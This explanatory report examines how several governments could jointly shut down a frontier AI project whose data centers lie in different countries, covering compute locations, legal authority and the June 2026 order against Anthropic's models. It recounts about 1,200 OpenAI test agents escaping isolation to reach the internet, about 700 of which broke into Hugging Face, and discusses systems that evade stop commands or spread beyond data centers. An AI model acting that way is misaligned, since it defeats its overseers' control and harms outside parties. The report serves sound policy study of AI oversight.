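# Coordinated shutdown of an AI project whose data centers lie in several countries

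## What does it take to stop one AI project in several countries?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train and run them in data centers, large buildings full of specialized chips that can draw as much electricity as a city. Most of these buildings are in the United States, but a growing number are in the Gulf, Europe and elsewhere. A frontier project, meaning one developer's whole effort to train and run such systems, may therefore have machines in several countries. No single government would have police powers at every site, so stopping the project in an emergency would require several governments to act against one company, perhaps within hours of each other. In a coordinated shutdown, several governments issue shutdown orders against one project, timed to take effect together.

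### Training, inference and weights

An AI model consists largely of its weights, a file of numbers that determine what the model produces from a given input. During training, software repeatedly runs examples through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 experts with advisers from more than 30 countries, estimates that the most computationally intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In later stages, developers have the model attempt tasks, such as programming problems, and reward it for correct answers. Inference is the use of the trained model, whether to answer a customer's question or to work as an agent, a system that carries out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. Training and inference both need compute, which means chips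 and the power and networks that serve them.

A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run one copy, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Serving millions of customers takes far more. Anyone who has a model's weights and enough chips can run it. Barnett puts the weights of the top openly published models at about one terabyte. A file that size fits on a portable drive and takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection.

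Developers spread a project over many sites mainly because of electricity. The largest training runs of mid-2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can supply that much to one customer. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, though neither company has published the distances between them. Usually, each site gets a full copy of the model and a different share of the training data, and the sites merge their changes at intervals. Some companies instead divide the model itself between sites. *PowerScale* (2026) cites Microsoft's "AI superfactory" as an example and notes that this method needs constant, very fast links between the sites.

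Distance limits how training can be spread across sites. In a simulation by the fiber maker Corning, *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), the best separation between two training clusters was 10 to 100 km, which would usually keep a run inside one country. Newer methods merge the clusters' changes to the model far less often, up to 500 times less according to Kryś and colleagues, and so tolerate slower links. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes training a small model, with 0.6 billion weights, across three public supercomputers: LUMI in Finland, Frontier in the United States and Snellius in the Netherlands. Sites could join and leave during the run, and the software treated any number of active sites, including zero, as normal. This shows that engineers can build a training run that continues after one country's site goes offline,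 though it does not establish that a model a thousand times larger could train across an ocean without a heavy loss of efficiency.

Inference is easier to spread across countries than training, because copies of a model that serve different customers don't need to exchange anything. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for protecting weights against theft, describes training as running on purpose-built clusters and inference as running on rented chips, in shared data centers and at scattered locations. Rules that require data to stay within a country also favor local sites for inference, and *ScaleAcross* (2026) names them as one reason to spread training too. A project could therefore plausibly do most of its training at a few sites at home and serve customers from many sites abroad. However, a host government could not assume that the sites in its country would only run inference, because chips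 that run a model can generally train one as well.

### Who controls a site

As many as five private parties may share control of one data center. The developer decides which programs run there. The chips may belong to the developer or to a cloud company that rents them out. A landlord may own the building. An operator runs the machines day to day, and its staff have the keys and the switches. A utility, or a power plant beside the site, supplies the electricity. Two states have authority over these firms: the host state, where the data center is, and the home state, where the developer has its legal seat and management. These are the same state for an American developer's site in Texas but not for its site in Norway, where the operator or the cloud company may come from a third country.

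These parties can stop different things. A developer can end its own programs at every site by remote command if its controls still work. A cloud company can close the developer's account, but this stops only the programs on its own chips. An operator can switch off one building. A utility can cut the power, although backup generators may keep the site running for some time. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI agents, notes more generally that control is divided among many actors and that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

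Governments have authority over these parties on two grounds, territory and nationality. A state has authority over people, companies and machines inside its borders, whoever owns them, and can send police to a site there. It also has authority over its own companies wherever they do business, and can order their managers to act abroad and punish them at home if they refuse. It cannot send officers into another country to enforce the order unless that country consents. A host state can therefore physically intervene at the site within its borders, while the company's home state can direct the company's decisions at every site, but only as long as the company is willing and able to obey.

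In June 2026, a US government order to an American company changed which AI models people in every country could use, without the help of any host state. Perez recounts that on June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national. Anthropic had no way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Worldwide access returned on July 1. But Anthropic complied, though under protest, and the order restricted access to the models without requiring any data center to shut down.

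### Four levels of stopping

"Stopping" an AI project can mean at least four things.

| Level | What ends | What goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model from customers | Outside access | The developer's own use of the model, its tests, and all training |
| Stop inference | All use of trained models, the developer's own included | Training, and any copies of a model that act as part of it |
| Stop training | Work on new and improved models | Use of existing models, unless a second order ends it |
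| Secure the weights | Copying, and restarting from stored files | Copies that left before the order; also every running program, if nobody has stopped inference and training |

In an emergency, shutting down an AI project means stopping both inference and training. Withdrawing its models from customers does much less, as an incident in July 2026 shows. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities internally, with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test would have continued even if OpenAI had switched off every product it sold. Withdrawal from customers would also not stop a model that does AI research inside the company. Barnett warns that such a model could drive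 rapid progress through inference alone, with no new large training run and no outside user.

Inference and training also overlap. When a developer rewards a model for completing tasks, the model has to attempt those tasks, so agents are running during training. An order that forbade only the "use" or "deployment" of a model might not stop them.

Securing the weights is the hardest of the four to confirm. Ordinary training leaves many copies, because the developer runs the model on different machines at once and saves checkpoints, intermediate versions from which a run can resume. Barnett calls verifiably deleting weights an unsolved problem. Even an honest developer could not prove to a foreign government that no copy survives. Governments could still guard the storage, cut the network links and take custody of the drives. That would preserve the weights as evidence and allow a restart if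 the alarm proved false, but it would not secure a copy that someone had already taken.

### The emergency, and how it differs from a pause

Two kinds of emergency might lead governments to consider a shutdown. In one, a developer has lost control of its system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" only for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. It judged current systems incapable of this, based on evidence from before December 2025. The July incident does not meet the definition because OpenAI regained control, but Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI needed four more days to trace it to its own agents. In September, Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, though he did not quantify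 it, as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported.

In the other emergency, the system still obeys, but it is improving itself so fast that neither the developer nor any government can keep up. A model does the research that produces a better model, which does the next round faster. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter claiming that their employers are close to fully automating AI research, according to a summary by IFP, a Washington think tank. AI researchers disagree about whether full automation would lead to runaway progress.

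A shutdown is useful only while someone can still find the machines. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible, and the difference depends largely on where the system is. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write that switching off a system is technically fairly simple while it remains inside data centers, but they doubt that anyone could do it once the system has spread to personal computers. Coordinated shutdown applies to the easier case, in which the system still runs wholly or mainly at the project's own sites.

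The developer would normally act first. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a procedure that OpenAI set up after the Hugging Face incident. An AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous behavior, and the staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. If such a procedure works, governments have little to coordinate. They need to step in when the developer refuses to stop, disputes the evidence, or gives the command to stop and finds that the system has got around it.

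Shutting down one project differs from a general pause on AI development, although the two need some of the same tools, such as a record of where the chips are. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent every training run above an agreed size, whoever conducts it. Barnett's similar plan would let existing models keep running if they are safe, and would rest on an agreement between the United States and China, with each checking the other's compliance for years. A shutdown of one project would stop its inference as well as its training, but leave other developers free to work. Only the home state and the hosts must take part, so fewer governments have to agree, and China's consent matters only if some of the machines are there. But because the shutdown targets one company, a host could suspect the others of using an emergency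 to cripple it for the benefit of its rivals.

### An invented example, and four conditions

A hypothetical project has data centers that draw 2,000 megawatts (MW) of power: 1,600 MW in the United States, 200 MW in the United Arab Emirates, and 100 MW each in Norway and the United Kingdom. The developer is American, so the United States is both the home state and the host of four fifths of the compute, while the other three governments are only hosts. Each foreign site could still supply roughly as much power as a frontier training run used two or three years ago, and could run a great many copies of a model already trained.

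To stop this 2 GW project everywhere, governments would need people who can find the right machines at each site and halt them, with or without the operator's help. Each country would also need a legal rule that allows an official to give that particular company the order quickly enough. Perez's analysis of 1,213 incidents of AI harm suggests that this technical capacity and legal authority are often missing. Nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of the incidents. Where a stop had been possible in principle, the missing element was mostly technical capacity for agents and mostly legal authority for economic and informational harms. Language models coded the incidents, so the proportions are rough. Perez also surveyed forty legal and policy instruments and found binding requirements to stop in only seven, none of which fully explains how to coordinate an interruption.

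The American, Emirati, Norwegian and British governments would also have to agree on what evidence or event justifies a shutdown, and each would then have to decide to join. No shared standard exists for this. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) from the research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response, even in AI companies' own safety frameworks.

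The last condition is that all the sites stop at the same time. If the Norwegian site stops twelve hours after the American ones, the project can use that time to keep running the model on 100 MW of chips or to send its weights to a fifth country.

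## Where is frontier AI compute located?

About three quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and the American share grew between 2024 and 2026. Roughly a tenth is in China. The rest is spread across the Gulf, Europe, Southeast Asia and other regions, which have a few large sites and much more planned capacity. An American frontier project would therefore have most of its machines in the United States. Chinese developers depend more on foreign sites.

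### Shares by country

Since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, an overview by the San Francisco research group Epoch AI. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries combined. This is the broadest estimate, and it is based on customs records, plus the chips that countries make for themselves. The United States received 60 to 63 percent of new AI compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025, and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *Chart of the Week*, a Banyan Hill investor newsletter that cites Epoch's figures.

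These are shares of computing power, which can differ from shares of chips. China received 18 percent of the chips but less than 10 percent of the computing power, because its chips are weaker on average.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, estimates that about 75 percent of high-performance AI compute was in the United States in 2025 and less than 5 percent was in the European Union. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appeared to hold less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses. The report draws partly on Epoch's data, so its agreement with Epoch is only weak confirmation of Epoch's estimates.

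The total is also growing fast. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch's data on individual sites, shows their combined power at 1.2 gigawatts (GW) in January 2024, 3.0 GW a year later, 7.5 GW in January 2026 and 13.3 GW that September. The series spreads each site's growth evenly between observations, so it can somewhat overstate the capacity switched on at a given time. Even so, more than half of that September's capacity was less than a year old, so a government that relied on a list of sites from 2025 would miss most of the machines.

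### How researchers find and measure the sites

Customs data show which country a chip went to, but not which building. To track the buildings, Epoch AI keeps a second database, which lists individual data centers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its staff gather leads from news reports, company statements and other databases, then search satellite images for three features that distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: rows of cooling units, rows of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation.

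The number of cooling units at a site and the size of their fans also indicate roughly how much power its chips can draw, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, which almost exactly matched a figure in a local permit. Where Epoch could compare its model's estimates with another figure, they were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. An early estimate for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin was an unrealistic 1,500 MW because staff had mistaken one kind of cooler for another.

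Permits are a useful source on American data centers. Developers usually need one for backup generators, which pollute the air, and it lists the generators' number and capacity. Satellite images can also show whether a data center is running. In December 2025, some of the coolers at an Alibaba site in Zhangbei, northern China, had snow in their fan openings. Warm air would have melted the snow, so Epoch concluded that those coolers were off.

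The gaps in this method matter for a shutdown:

- Epoch estimated in November 2026 that its database covered 45 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence range of 30 to 78 percent. It may miss many sites under 100 MW.
- Most of the listed sites are American, partly because American permits are often online. Epoch accepts smaller sites abroad to correct for this, so a count of its entries doesn't give national shares.
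- Some buildings have no visible cooling. A standard Amazon data center can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any fans outside.
- The user of a site is often secret, even when the owner is known.

China's compute is even harder to estimate. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat Epoch's figures for Chinese systems as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and the country discloses little. Smuggling also makes customs records incomplete. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in about a third of China's total compute by the end of 2025.

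Outside researchers' coverage of AI data centers is improving quickly. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that Epoch AI's July count covered just over 60 sites and 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute, with three Chinese sites in the top 60. By September, the count covered 86 sites and 44 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But a government planning a shutdown couldn't rely on outside researchers for a complete list, so it would need records from the developer or from the companies that rent chips to the developer.

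### The largest running sites

On November 30, 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Centers* covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power, meaning the power available to the computers. Cooling and other equipment bring the total to 20.4 GW. The five largest sites were all in the United States, though three days earlier *Data Centers* had ranked a Malaysian site fifth.

The table lists those six sites and three smaller ones in China, Norway and Australia. It includes only capacity that Epoch counts as running.

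| Site | Owner | AI developer | IT power running (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis, United States | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI | 1,246 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana, United States | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas, United States | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 |
| Prometheus, Ohio, United States | Meta | Meta | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, United States | Microsoft | Not stated | 636 |
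| Nusajaya, Johor, Malaysia | DayOne | Not stated | 473 |
| Zhangbei, Hebei, China | Alibaba | Alibaba (likely) | 169 |
| Øvrebø, Norway | CoreWeave | OpenAI (speculative) | 42 |
| Southgate Melbourne, Australia | Firmus | Not stated | 41 |

Electrical power is a poor guide to computing capacity when data centers use different chips. The Norwegian site has a quarter of Zhangbei's electrical power, but Epoch estimates that it has about 60 percent more computing capacity, because it runs recent Nvidia chips and Zhangbei runs chips that Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

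"Owner" is also ambiguous, because Epoch groups buildings by who owns the hardware or operates the facility, and these can be different companies. In Norway, the local company Bulk Infrastructure built the data center, and Epoch assumes that CoreWeave, an American cloud company, leases all 42 MW of it. OpenAI may be CoreWeave's customer there, though Epoch labels this "speculative". If it is, a Norwegian official looking for the machines OpenAI uses would have to go through Bulk Infrastructure and CoreWeave.

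Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. At the end of 2025, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute. All five are American, as are most of the frontier developers.

### Announced capacity and Stargate UAE

The foreign share looks much larger if one counts announced projects. The best-known is Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI and its partners announced in May 2025. G42, an Emirati technology group, is to build it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. Press reports give three different sizes for the project. The first phase, which the partners expected to open in 2026, is 200 MW. The full OpenAI cluster is 1 GW, about as much as New Carlisle has now. The surrounding campus, with room for other users, is 5 GW, a quarter to a third of the combined power of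 all 99 sites in Epoch's database.

It is unclear whether the first 200 MW was running by December 2026. No Gulf site in Epoch's database was above 473 MW in its late-November ranking, but a 200 MW building would be too small to appear near the top. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors estimate that an Emirati data center takes about 22 months on average from approval to running chips, before any delay from the war in Iran. If approval came with the announcement, an average project would open around March 2027. A project with this much government support could be faster, so an opening in late 2026 is plausible. But the Emirati share of OpenAI's running compute should count as zero until someone confirms that the site is running.

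Other plans are at least as uncertain. In 2025, OpenAI also announced Stargate projects in Norway and the United Kingdom, and xAI, now SpaceXAI, announced a 500 MW data center in Saudi Arabia with the state-owned company Humain. An announcement alone is weak evidence of future capacity. For example, in June 2025 the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in building the European Union's "AI Gigafactories", which are large computing sites. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, by June 2026 the Commission had not issued the formal call for proposals, and construction had not begun. By comparison, OpenAI's site in Abilene received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 of them by December 2025.

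France has plans for gigawatt-scale sites, but the Carnegie report predicts that they will at best match what the industry leaders built years earlier. Germany ranks last among the ten countries in the report's financial model because projects there take longest to open. American projects also face delays. Microsoft, for example, paused work on the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025.

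Epoch counts planned data centers more strictly, listing one only if construction has started and the project has a good chance of completion. In the September data that Globaia republished, capacity still rises to 35.7 GW by January 2030, nearly three times what was running in September.

If the Carnegie model is right, how much of this growth goes abroad depends mainly on how quickly data centers can be brought online. For a 100 MW American data center worth about $10 billion over its life, a one-year delay costs about $540 million, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. The United States averages 24 months from approval to running chips, slightly slower than the Emirates. If American projects took a year longer, the country would fall to fifth place in the model, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. American permitting rules and power shortages could therefore push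 sites abroad within a few years. No such shift was visible in the customs data by mid-2026, when the American share of new compute was still rising.

### Do American developers train abroad?

Outside observers can rarely tell whether a developer trains models at a site or only serves customers from it. The site's location doesn't reveal this, and it is often unknown which company uses the site. Epoch describes the data centers it tracks as places where companies may experiment on, train and run models, but doesn't sort them by use.

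The biggest training runs need the biggest sites, and most of those are American, which suggests that most of these runs take place in the United States. The known examples of training over several sites are also there. Microsoft's "AI superfactory" links its Fairwater data centers in Atlanta and Wisconsin, and Meta's Prometheus in Ohio is spread over more than one site. Corning's fiber simulation gives a technical reason to keep linked clusters close together. Epoch's database can hide such links, because it treats buildings more than about 10 km apart as separate data centers even if one training run uses both.

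This evidence gives little support to the idea that American developers routinely split their largest training runs between countries, but foreign sites may still be used for training as well as for serving customers. The Norwegian data center has about 20,000 advanced Nvidia chips, near the bottom of Barnett's range for training a frontier model. It would be small for training a new flagship model, but it could train a smaller model or handle a later stage of training. Nusajaya, with more than ten times the power, is large enough for runs that counted as frontier training in 2025.

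### What share of a developer's compute is abroad?

Public data don't show precisely where any large developer's compute is located. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of the total compute each developer uses, but these aren't broken down by location, and the site database often doesn't list who uses a site. Rough calculations are still possible for three companies.

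OpenAI's largest confirmed site in the table is Abilene, with 824 MW. If OpenAI also uses all 42 MW in Norway, about 5 percent of the combined capacity is outside the United States. Adding the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would raise that share to about 23 percent. Both percentages are probably too high because OpenAI rents substantial other capacity in the United States, although smaller rented sites abroad would raise the foreign share.

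SpaceXAI has Colossus 2 in Tennessee and a much smaller 17 MW cluster in Atlanta. Its foreign share across these two sites is zero, and would stay zero unless the Saudi plan goes ahead. The table lists only one Anthropic site, New Carlisle, which isn't enough to calculate a share.

The national figures provide a check. If American companies used all the compute in the United States and all of the 18 percent that is in neither the United States nor China, 20 percent of their combined compute would be abroad. The real figure is probably lower because European, Gulf and Chinese companies use part of that 18 percent, though a single developer could be well above the average. The hypothetical project from the first section, with 400 of its 2,000 MW abroad, therefore has a larger share of its compute abroad than a typical American project of late 2026. It is closer to OpenAI if OpenAI had a working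 site in Abu Dhabi.

### Chinese developers and Southeast Asia

American rules restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, so Chinese companies rent them in other countries. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access to foreign data centers would supply about 24 percent of China's compute by the end of 2026 and 31 percent by the end of 2027, according to *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026), from the Brazilian news site iG. Three quarters of those data centers are in Southeast Asia. *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, puts the rented share at two fifths. The estimates differ because cloud companies, as IFP notes, rarely name their customers or say how much capacity each one uses.

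China rents a modest amount of foreign compute in absolute terms. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, ServerNews' Russian summary of the IFP study, puts it at the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, out of 4.6 million in total. Colossus 2 alone has the equivalent of almost 1.5 million.

Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes Chinese companies renting computing power abroad, in places such as Singapore, both to train models and to run them. Training abroad is thus easier to document for Chinese companies than for American ones, and shutting down a Chinese project could require Singapore or Malaysia to act alongside China. The Malaysian government might not know which data centers to enter, since the chips would belong to a cloud company that doesn't publish its customer list.

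A new American rule may again change where frontier AI compute is located. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began to require licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and capped the compute that Chinese companies may rent. On ChinaTalk's podcast, two former White House officials discussed the possibility that Chinese developers might move their rented computing from Johor to data centers in northern Virginia if the cap doesn't apply inside the United States. That would make the United States a host state for Chinese projects.

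## Could one government stop a project alone?

The United States could probably stop an American project everywhere without another government's help, if the developer obeyed and still controlled its own systems. If either condition failed, American officials could still enter the sites in the United States, but stopping the sites abroad would depend on whoever runs them and on the host governments. No other country has comparable reach over a Western project.

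### The case for acting alone

The US government can put pressure on the developer, the cloud company and the chip designer, all of which are American for most Western projects. An order to a developer's managers in San Francisco covers what the company runs in Norway as well as in Texas, and the managers can carry it out remotely. If they stall, the government can order the cloud company to close the developer's account and switch off the machines.

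*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far American authority over operators extends abroad. The study used public information to look for the operator of each of 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, together worth $360 billion. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these made up 48 percent of the total investment, which the study uses as a stand-in for computing power.

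| Operator | Share of investment, all projects | Share of investment, AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| American | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 5% | 0% |
| From the host country | 11% | 19% |
| From any other country | Negligible | 0% |
| Not identified | 36% | 25% |

If these proportions held for the roughly 18 percent of AI compute outside both the United States and China, American companies would operate 9 or 10 percent of the world's total there, in addition to the 72 percent in the United States. This estimate is rough because data collection ended in 2024, before OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, and because some of the planned projects may never open.

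American chip rules also apply to foreign operators. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule covers foreign data centers that rent computing power to companies from China, Russia, Iran and certain other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data center needs an American license once such a company can use more computing power than the equivalent of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule can cover chips already installed if the data center starts using them for such a customer. The United States could in principle apply the same approach to any developer, and an operator that wants more Nvidia chips has a strong reason to comply.

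### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The best evidence that one government could stop a project alone is the order that made Anthropic withdraw two models worldwide. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public, with filters that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive work.

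On Thursday night, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its compute. At least five other companies also called the administration. An official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

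Anthropic had cut off users' access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and about nine hours after the phone call. Some press reports say the written order set the 90-minute deadline, but that order took effect immediately.

The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to the models inside or outside the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds the letter cited: a power to control emerging technology essential to national security, and a rule against helping military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The letter didn't explain the specific danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable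 5* (2026).

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, publicly gave the government's side. He said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow. The demonstration it had seen revealed a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to every company would halt almost all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was disproportionate.

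Access came back in stages:

- On June 26, the Commerce Department waived the license for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).
- On June 30, the department lifted the license requirement for both models.
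- On July 1, Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide.

The government didn't publish a list of conditions for the models' return. The June 26 letter mentioned progress on the risks and Anthropic's promise to work with the government on release standards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that, by the company's count, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to new models, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, provide staff and compute for government testing, and help write an industry standard.

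### What the order did and didn't stop

The order showed that one government department can cut off customers everywhere from an American model within hours. Anthropic cut access on its own services and on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Allies could not veto the order. The European Union's cybersecurity agency had been about to join the program for selected partners but lost its invitation, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Outlook Business.

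It also showed that a formal order can work where persuasion has failed. By the government's account, Anthropic turned down an informal request and then obeyed a written order that it considered wrong. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model that month without an order, though Perez notes that it complied under protest. Both companies had a product at stake and expected to keep doing business in the United States. A company might behave differently if an order threatened its existence, or if its managers believed they were weeks from a decisive lead over their rivals.

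But the order only governed who could use two models. It didn't require Anthropic to stop training or switch off any machines, so it was far from a shutdown. The weights stayed where they were, and American employees could still use both models inside the company. Anthropic trained and tested the new filter during the suspension. All its other public models stayed online, and at least two companies, Cisco and Dragos, kept an older version of Mythos.

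The legal basis for anything broader was also weak. Export law controls what leaves the country or reaches a foreigner, which makes it an awkward tool for ordering Americans to stop training a model in Texas. Even its use against foreign customers was doubtful. The Commerce Department had advised companies for years that remote use of software is not an export, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that a customer receives only the model's answers and never sees its weights or code.

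No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once access returned. A developer that wanted to keep operating could also sue and ask a judge to suspend the order, which might gain it hours or days even if it lost.

Export law fits a model's weights better than its answers, because the weights are the technology itself. Rozenshtein makes this point about Anthropic's foreign employees, but it also matters for foreign data centers. A developer that runs its model in Norway has usually sent a copy of the weights there. The United States could forbid the developer to send more copies or to let anyone move the existing ones. That would help contain a project, but the machines in Norway could keep running the copy they have.

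### When an order to the company isn't enough

A government acting alone would find it hardest to stop a system that its developer can no longer control. The managers may be willing to obey, but their remote commands don't work, so someone has to cut the power or the network at each site. The developer may not even know that its system is causing the problem. In July 2026, OpenAI took four days to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, and until then an American official who wanted to stop the attack at its source wouldn't have known which company to call.

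If an American company operates a data center abroad, the US government can order the company to have its local staff switch off the machines. But those staff are subject to the host country's law. If the site were in Norway and Norwegian officials told the staff to keep it running, the United States could do little more than punish the company.

A host state could also pass a blocking statute, a law that forbids companies from obeying certain foreign orders. The European Union has one, but it covers only listed American laws, mainly sanctions against Cuba and Iran. It wouldn't protect an AI project unless the EU added to the list, which would be hard to do within hours. In an emergency, a direct instruction from the host's government to the operator would matter more.

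Many foreign sites have no American operator that the American government could order to shut down. Host-country companies operate sites that account for 19 percent of the AI investment in the study by Richardson and colleagues, and the operators of another 25 percent are unknown. The American share may also overstate how much American companies physically control, because the study counts a company as an operator if it either runs the building or sells cloud services from it. For example, the American company CoreWeave probably leases its data center at Øvrebø in southern Norway from the local company Bulk Infrastructure, which built it. If Bulk's staff control access to the building, an American order to CoreWeave would stop the programs on its chips but wouldn't give the American government control of the building.

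Several governments can have a legal claim to the same machines: the state where the machines are located, the operator's home state, and sometimes the state whose citizens' data they hold. Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim doesn't guarantee control, which depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. If the US government ordered an American operator in Abu Dhabi to stop and the Emirati government ordered it to continue, the operator would have to choose which to disobey. American penalties could do it far more harm in the long run, but the Emirati police could arrive the same day.

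Chip rules are too slow to settle such a conflict. An export ban stops new deliveries but leaves installed chips running. Even the November 2026 rule, which covers installed chips, gives existing data centers 90 days to get a license for customers they already serve.

Enforcement can take much longer, as in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. The American authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later. American agents carried out the on-site checks with the Singaporean police, and the investigation was still open in November 2026. An American supplier could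 stop selling to Megaspeed without Singapore's help, but that did not affect the chips Megaspeed already had.

### When one government is enough

The hypothetical project from the first section has 1,600 MW in the United States and a combined 400 MW in the United Arab Emirates, Norway and the United Kingdom. Whether the American government could shut down all 2,000 MW depends mostly on who obeys it and who can reach the machines.

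| Situation | Could the United States stop the foreign sites alone? |
|---|---|
| The developer obeys and its remote controls work | Yes, probably within hours |
| The developer refuses or has lost control, but American companies physically run the foreign sites and obey | Probably, if their local staff cooperate and the hosts don't interfere |
| The developer refuses or has lost control, and local companies run the foreign sites | Only if those companies choose to help; otherwise the hosts must act |
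| A host orders its site to keep running | Not quickly or reliably |

Even in the first case, the United States would have to trust the developer's word that the foreign machines had stopped, unless their host countries allowed inspections. It would also need people at the sites to guard the stored weights.

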